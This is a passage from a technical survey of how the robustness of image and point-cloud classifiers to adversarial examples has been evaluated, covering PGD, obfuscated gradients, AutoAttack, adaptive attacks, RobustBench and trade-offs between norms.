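On MNIST, almost four years of submissions improved on PGD with restarts by only 1.6 percentage points. But a single run of PGD was 4.5 points behind the best entry, so the result depended a good deal on how thoroughly the tester ran the attack. Both networks had been trained against PGD, so the leaderboards could not show how well PGD would measure other kinds of defence.

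Other projects encouraged outside attacks. The website robust-ml listed open-source defences with their claimed accuracy and any third-party analyses. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* let attackers query individual models, so that attacks and defences could adapt to each other. Its organisers wrote that most attacks fail because of side effects such as gradient masking.

### Defences that hid their gradients

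Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that gradient masking, which had made defensive distillation look robust, was common even among defences whose designers had tested them against iterative attacks. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design, and they distinguished three kinds.

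- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defence runs the input through a very long chain of computations.

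"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass to compute the prediction, but replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. If a defence cleans up an image x with a function g before classifying it, and g(x) is close to x, the simplest approximation is to treat g as returning x unchanged in the backward pass. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at g(x) and uses it to update x.

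Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, one pixel has the value 0.52, and the loss would rise if the classifier received a higher value. Rounding gives 0.5, and a tiny change to the pixel does not alter that result, so the true gradient is zero and ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 0.5, which is positive. Two steps of 0.02 take the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the classifier receives a higher value. The substitution has to be confined to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. Researchers who train spiking networks make a similar substitution, called a surrogate gradient.

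Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over several random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many of these patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

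Attackers got around vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and searches over z. The defence's long computation can then be left out of the gradient, because it has no effect on h(z).

The results are below. The budgets and norms follow each defence's own claims, so the rows are not a ranking.

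| Defence | Data set | What it does | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | converts each pixel value to a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | switches off units at random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | changes the image's size and position at random | 0% |
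| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | flags inputs that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | moves the image towards a more probable one | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | replaces the image with one from a generative model | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | reuses adversarial examples made for an earlier network | 15% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | trains on PGD examples | 47% |

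Athalye and colleagues counted the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one. It is slightly unfair to include the neighbour-distance method, since its designers proposed it for studying and detecting adversarial examples rather than as a defence.

The last two rows are the adversarial training methods, and neither showed obfuscated gradients. Cascade training claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget, where PGD training scored over 70%. At the full budget, PGD training scored 47%, in line with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues noted that the original evaluation had already included all their tests for masking. Their finding applies to the CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, so it does not conflict with the later evidence of masking in the MNIST network under ℓ2. They also cautioned that adversarial training was difficult at ImageNet's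 scale and that training on ℓ∞ examples gave only limited protection under other norms.

The robustness gained from adversarial training also depended on the attack used in training. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" combined its encoding with adversarial training against its own attack for discrete inputs, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Because the network had trained against a weak attack, BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below that of PGD training on ordinary images.

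For ℓ∞ defences, Athalye and colleagues made these repairs to PGD, which they ran for 100 to 10,000 steps. Their results therefore support using PGD as a basis for testing, but not using it unchanged on every model.

### Checking the attack

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned this experience into a checklist. Mądry, Goodfellow, Kurakin and Papernot were among the co-authors, so the advice came from inventors of both the main attacks and a broken defence. The paper recommended starting with PGD under ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack under ℓ2.

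Several of the checks, most of them from the 2018 paper, look for results that should be impossible if an attack works properly.

- An iterated attack should succeed more often than a single-step one. If it does not, it has probably got stuck.
- A white-box attack should beat black-box attacks and random search, because a white-box attacker can use those methods too. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results: accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another network.
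- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed on 100% of inputs, since the attacker can simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the original run was too short.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 usually needs up to 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, and they knew of one case that had needed a million. They also advised trying random starting points and said that using at least ten had proved effective. By that standard, the single 20-step run on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was a light test.

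Other recommendations were meant to stop designers from relying on PGD alone. Testing only with the attack used in training was likely to overstate robustness, even if that attack was the strongest known, because the network might have adapted to it specifically. Testing with the basic iterative method as well as PGD would add little, because the two are nearly identical. A gradient-free attack and a transfer attack would be more informative, because neither needs the defended model's gradients.

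Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to combine the results of different attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 in a set of 100, and another fools images 31 to 70. Accuracy is 60% under either attack, but an attacker who uses both fools 70 images, so the robust accuracy is 30%.

The checks can reveal a faulty attack, but a defence that passes all of them may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues called the items neither necessary nor sufficient, and pointed out that PGD training itself, one of the strongest defences known, did not satisfy them all. They had some reason to warn against following the list mechanically. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a defence paper, answers the checklist item by item in a later appendix. It reports using 20-step and 100-step PGD instead of FGSM, along with transfer attacks and random search, which is a much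 broader evaluation than most from 2016. But its entry for "state a precise threat model" mostly lists features that the defence lacks, such as a detector or a denoiser, and does not specify what the attacker can do.

### Practical reasons for adoption

PGD was also convenient. The configuration file for the MNIST challenge has just five attack settings: the budget, the number of steps, the step size, whether to start at random, and which loss to use. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes more work to set up, especially under ℓ∞.

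A basic PGD test also takes little compute. Twenty steps on 10,000 test images require 200,000 gradient computations, as many as four passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Some black-box attacks need over 100,000 queries for a single image. But with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, PGD requires 100 million gradient computations, equivalent to 2,000 passes through the training set. Researchers short of time thus had a reason to run the basic version, which was the most likely to overstate their defence's robustness.

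Fixing the budget produces one number, such as accuracy at ε = 8/255, that is easy to put in a table and compare across papers. The comparison is only fair if the attacks are equally thorough. The challenges helped to establish such budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Searching for the smallest adversarial change gives more information, because a single run shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows, whereas PGD has to run again for each budget.

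Software also made PGD easier to adopt, since researchers could take it from the challenge code or from general libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox. AdverTorch and the Mądry group's robustness library were also available by the time *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the AutoAttack ensemble. Ready-made code mattered because replication was slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defences as evaluating them.

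Finally, anyone who used adversarial training had already written a PGD attack and could reuse it for testing. This was probably the most natural route to adoption, and it led directly to the mistake Carlini and colleagues warned about, which was to test a defence only with the attack it had trained on.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether the norm ball was the right thing to test. They argued that most papers on defences studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. Well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes people could not notice, and did not find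 one.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" described attackers with quite different constraints. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or add a large border to evade automatic detection. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Even in researchers' favourite example, an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, the attacker could cover the sign or knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

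They also tried less subtle attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Changing only the background pixels, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to 0% while leaving the digits readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle fooled the network after a median of six queries. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that the network could resist such changes, so the attacks do not refute its ℓ∞ results. They do show that those results are little guide to how the network performs against an attacker who only needs to keep the digit legible.

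Gilmer and colleagues added that an attacker could submit unaltered images until the model made a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy, as PGD training does, make this attack easier.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed in part, arguing in a separate passage that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers will be present. In the earlier CIFAR-10 results for PGD training, the ordinary wide network scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under PGD, while the PGD-trained one scored 87.3% and 45.8%. These results suggest that, if all errors matter equally, the PGD-trained network does better only when more than about 16% of inputs are under attack.

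Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, replied to the wider objection in 2019. They accepted that norm-bounded attacks were a highly limited model of real threats, but valued the problem for being precise enough that researchers could make and test claims about it. They also argued that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Mądry and colleagues had made a similar case in 2017, calling robustness to well-defined attackers a stepping stone towards fully resistant models.

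Some reasons for studying worst cases don't involve attackers. Carlini and colleagues described a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search might find it. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to such motives and criticized only papers that claimed to improve security.

The stepping-stone argument holds only if progress inside the norm ball carries over to other attacks, and the early evidence for that was poor. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended the norm ball as a toy problem in 2014, hoping that its solution would generalise. The best defences instead trained directly on the norm-ball objective, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*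 announced a contest with no size limit, in which attackers would submit arbitrary inputs once defenders had beaten a fixed set of attacks in a warm-up round.

The claim that failure inside the ball predicts failure outside it is stronger, but it holds only if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball and others outside it, as someone who uploads an altered image file can. If the attacker can only change the scene in front of a sensor, a low PGD score shows that the model has a weakness, but not that the attacker could exploit it.

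## Stronger image benchmarks since 2020

By the end of 2019, designers of defences had a checklist for testing their work, but they still had to tune the attack themselves. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could test their defences poorly. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD, and the other two use different search methods.

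### Why plain PGD overestimates robustness

One cause is the fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss usually levelled off early, at a value below the highest they reached by other means. Most of the 1,000 steps may therefore not raise the loss, which makes the number of steps a poor guide to an attack's strength.

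Cross-entropy causes a different problem, because its gradient can round to zero. The gradient with respect to the logits is p − 1 for the correct class, where p is that class's probability, and equals the class probability for each wrong class. If the correct logit leads every other by 110, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while p rounds to 1. PGD needs only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would still be useful, but the sign of zero is zero and the input stops changing. This failure made defensive distillation look robust, and it can affect any network with large logits.

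Croce and Hein showed that dividing all the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by a constant made PGD far more effective, although it left every prediction unchanged. The network came from the 2019 paper "Controlling Neural Level Sets". Without the division, even their improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

The remaining cause is that most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it such as FGSM, so whatever defeated one attack tended to defeat them all.

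### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD asks the tester only for the total number of steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
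- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point so far. The search therefore ranges across the ball at first and later stays near the best point. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step size starts at 16, and three halvings bring it to 2, the value Mądry and colleagues used in training.

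The update also carries some momentum from the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the new point is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

In the earlier one-coordinate example, with loss δ(0.12 − δ), plain PGD with a step of 0.04 moved δ back and forth between 0.04 and 0.08 and never reached the peak at 0.06. Because those moves never raise the loss, Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.02 and return to 0.04. Ignoring momentum, its next step would land on the peak.

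Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that did best most often, with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

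Auto-PGD's step-size rule lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered it by more than 4. Auto-PGD mostly did worse than plain PGD on networks with masked gradients, where plain PGD worked best with an extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein compared PGD with such large steps to an "informed random search".

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

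The Carlini–Wagner loss, the best wrong logit minus the correct one, avoids the softmax, but its value still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein divided this margin by another difference between logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5 because the factor of 100 cancels. The same scaling reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.15 to a number too small for 32-bit arithmetic, and its gradient disappears. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

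The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. It also ranks the outputs in Cevher's dog example better than cross-entropy, which gave a higher loss to a harmless spread of probability than to a real mistake. With 0.26 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.25 for each of the others, the second- and third-largest logits are equal, so the DLR loss is −1, the worst value for an attacker. With 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, the loss is positive.

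The formula needs at least three classes. A targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen wrong class and needs at least four. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, running the targeted attack once for each of nine wrong classes beat five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 networks, sometimes by more than 10 points.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with the targeted DLR loss, at 100 steps each. An image that survives all ten runs has been through 1,000 gradient steps, 50 times as many as in a basic 20-step PGD test.

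The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves the input towards it. FAB uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, which helps against some kinds of gradient masking.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, observes the network's scores and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, using up to 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks when the network's gradients are informative, but it can fool networks on which those attacks fail.

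An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Carlini and colleagues recommended this image-by-image combination in 2019.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one of the 49 models without randomness, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

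AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% without any tuning for this network. The best entry in the public challenge as of August 2018 had left it at 44.71%. On their MNIST network, AutoAttack left 88.50%. Square Attack alone left 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left 90.57%. Square Attack uses random search, which a white-box attack should beat, so PGD seems to have measured this network's robustness imperfectly, even under the ℓ∞ norm the network was trained for.

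These CIFAR-10 results show how differently the attacks can fail. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
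| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Feature scattering trailed PGD training by more than 7 points, although it had appeared to lead by more than 13. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best, whereas cross-entropy Auto-PGD was 89 points behind in one case.

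For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every step and dropped FAB from AutoAttack, because FAB stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. AutoAttack measured less robustness than claimed in all nine tests of such models, by more than 10 points in seven.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.50% under the AutoAttack ensemble. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

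### Attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) were less encouraging about automatic testing in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still found attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

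Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Designers had often tested their defences with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own. They also tended to build complicated attacks, while the successful ones were close to ordinary gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues started by reading each paper and its code for likely weak points. If a defence had many components, they looked for the one or two that mattered and attacked those.

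Tramèr and colleagues emphasised what they called a consistent loss, one whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many designers had used losses without this property, so their attacks could have failed even with a perfect optimiser. For defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs, Tramèr and colleagues often had to change the attack's goal as well. One approach was to alter the input until its values at an inner layer of the network matched those of a natural image from another class, which left little for the detector to flag. AutoAttack has no such step, and counts any wrong label as a success even if a detector would have caught the input.

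Several of the thirteen defences also had a version that added adversarial training, and their designers expected the combination to be stronger than either method alone. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself because, as with thermometer encoding two years earlier, the attack used in training was too weak.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein's results qualify this a little. They tested four of the same defences, and for at least one version of each, AutoAttack cut the claimed accuracy by more than 20 points without adaptation. An automatic test can therefore expose many weak defences, but a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack designed for it.

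### RobustBench and its entry rules

The RobustBench leaderboard deals with this problem by restricting which defences may enter. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, argue that a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately for most models that meet three conditions:

- the gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero;
- the model involves no randomness when it makes a prediction;
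- the model does not run an optimisation loop to make a prediction.

These limits exist because defences outside them often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules would exclude much of the 2018 group of defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning use randomness, and Defense-GAN searches its generative model for a matching image. A spiking network would fail the gradient condition as written, because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers have since built separate attack ensembles for such networks.

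Inclusion in RobustBench does not prove that a defence's gradients are informative. A late-2020 version listed k-winners-take-all at 18.50% robust accuracy, although a longer Square Attack had already shown that figure to be too high. Exclusion is also not evidence that a defence is weak.

The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The 2024 defence MixedNUTS scores 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version, according to an earlier copy of the table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. The leaderboard uses the lower figure.

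### Current scores, and what raised them

In the list that accompanied the RobustBench software in May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It comes from "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" (Bartoldson et al., 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still ranks it first. The table shows how robust accuracy has risen since the 2017 network. In the network column, the first number is the depth and the second is the width relative to a standard ResNet.

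| Year | Main change | WideResNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabelled extra images | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra images, larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | synthetic images | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | further scaling | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the three years to 2020 and by about 8 in the next four. The 2026 list has no CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries from after 2024. The leading model still misclassifies a fifth of the test images under attack that it classifies correctly without one.

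Better training accounts for part of the gain. The late-2020 RobustBench list includes a network of the size Mądry and colleagues used, trained without extra data, that scores 56.17% under the same AutoAttack test, 12 points above their result.

Extra training images also made a large difference. The 2020 paper "Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples" offers the clearest comparison, because it includes the same 70-16 network trained with and without them. The network scored 65.87% with the extra images and 57.14% without. Extra data probably helps so much because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical run, in which robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then falls steadily as training continues.

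Real images were at first a better source of extra training data than synthetic ones. In a 2021 comparison on the same network design, real images gave 66.56% robust accuracy and synthetic images 64.20%. Better image generators then made synthetic data much more useful. According to the table in *Initial Query*, the leading entries of 2023 used an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

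Network size has a smaller effect, but a consistent one when data is plentiful. With extra images, going from a 28-10 to a 70-16 network raised the 2020 method's robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%, and the 2023 method gained a similar 3.4 points. Without extra images, the 2020 method gained only 0.3 points between a 34-20 and a 70-16 network, but this comparison is loose because the 34-20 network is already large.

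The leader scores 93.68% on unaltered images, against 94.78% for RobustBench's ordinary network. This gap may understate the loss of clean accuracy, because the ordinary network is a much smaller 28-10 model trained in the standard way. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found a substantial loss. Its CIFAR-10 models reached at most 64% robust accuracy, so the finding may not apply to the current leaders.

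### Cheaper and stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

Running AutoAttack on networks of this size takes a lot of compute, so some researchers now shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used Square Attack and both versions of Auto-PGD but not FAB, and tested only a quarter of the images. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, an error that is small for most purposes but large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

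*Auto-ART* (2026) uses a quick score called RDI to screen models before a full test. Across ten models, the RDI ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, which means that, without ties, the two rankings ordered about 91% of model pairs the same way. The screening was about 30 times as fast. However, ten models are a small sample, and some accuracies in the paper's reference table differ from RobustBench's. For one 28-10 network, the table lists 64.58%, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

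Progress towards a stronger attack has been modest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, the non-zero-sum attack that maximises the margin of each wrong class in turn, matches AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. This suggests that careful targeting accounts for much of AutoAttack's strength on adversarially trained networks. The other attacks are still useful, because these networks mostly have informative gradients and Square Attack is included for those that do not.

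Plain PGD remains in use alongside these tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, which it calls the most reliable benchmark. PGD results allow comparisons with older papers, and a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack results suggests masked gradients.

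### Robustness under one norm and under another

All the scores above apply to one norm and one budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers that can choose between norms. Besides ℓ∞, they used the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 under ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, under ℓ1.

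Neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ1 ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of them by 4/255, for a total of about 48, six times the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 attacker can change seven values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ attacker cannot do because its limit is less than 0.02 per value.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a model may be unable to resist both attackers, using an artificial problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class label. Each of d weak features has a mean of +η for class +1 and −η for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, a single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the sum of all the weak features averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class about 98% of the time.

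An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can hardly affect the strong feature, but can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which is enough to reverse the sign of their average sum. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands ℓ∞ attacks but fails under ℓ1 attacks, while one that relies on the weak features withstands ℓ1 attacks but fails under ℓ∞ attacks.

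Combining the weak and strong features does not help. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example from class +1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example from class −1, the two altered examples follow the same distribution. No classifier can tell them apart, and any label it gives is wrong for one of them. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

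Real images are not built this way, and Tramèr and Boneh did not claim that the trade-off must be as severe for them, but their CIFAR-10 experiments showed a clear trade-off. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever norm works on each image.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |
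| the more damaging of the two for each image | not compared here | 61.1% |

Training against ℓ1 thus carried over to ℓ∞ much better than the reverse. Training against both worked best, but models trained separately for each attack scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, so a model with no trade-off could have reached 66.2%. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of attacks.

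On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together only seemed to resist all three. Even with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in its training, it learned the same kind of gradient-masking threshold filters as the 2017 network. Attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

Changes outside the norm balls also reduce accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between ℓ∞ noise and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network against both kinds of change and reached 65.7%, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise reduced that to 56.0%. Robust networks can also do worse than ordinary ones under natural changes. Croce and colleagues showed that an ordinary network recognised 74.4% of images under heavy artificial fog, while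 three ℓ∞-robust networks recognised between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of image corruptions that includes this fog.

Newer evidence on norms supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten models, which suggests that a score under one norm is still a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can switch to another. The errors in its leaderboard data make the exact size of the gap uncertain.

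## Point clouds: what counts as a small change, 2018–2026

The norms used on images combine the changes to individual pixels in different ways, but they all compare each pixel with its original value. This works because a pixel keeps its place in the grid. A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates, and has no such grid. It often comes from a depth camera or a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses. Researchers who applied PGD to point clouds had to decide how to measure a change before they could limit it, and they have not settled on one measure.

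### No order, no grid and no fixed size

Most of this work uses ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 CAD models of objects in 40 categories, such as chairs, bottles and aeroplanes. Researchers typically sample 1,024 points from the surface of each object and scale the cloud to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The points are stored as a list, but their order has no meaning. PointNet, the classifier that most of the attacks target, is designed to ignore the order. It computes features for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points (max pooling).

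An attacker can change a point cloud in more ways than an image. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) pointed out in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that an attacker can add points anywhere in space but can't add pixels to an image of fixed size. An attacker can also move or remove existing points.

An ordinary norm compares two lists of coordinates row by row, so each new point has to be matched to one old point. Suppose a cloud has two points, at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and someone swaps the two rows. The cloud and PointNet's output stay the same, but each row has changed by 2, so the ℓ2 size of the change is √8, or about 2.8. An attacker who starts from the stored list and shifts each row a little avoids this problem, because each row still represents the same point. The matching is lost once the attacker adds, removes or resamples points.

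### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Two distances do without the matching. Both start by finding, for each point a in the attacked cloud A, the nearest point b in the original cloud B. Chamfer distance averages the gaps, and Hausdorff distance takes the largest:

C(A, B) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a∈A} min_{b∈B} ‖a − b‖₂

H(A, B) = max_{a∈A} min_{b∈B} ‖a − b‖₂

Suppose a point cloud has 100 points on a sphere. One attacker moves a single point outward by 0.3, making a spike. Another moves all 100 points outward by 0.03, inflating the sphere slightly. In both cases, each moved point is still closer to its own original position than to any other original point.

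| Change | ℓ2 size | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one point by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| all points by 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

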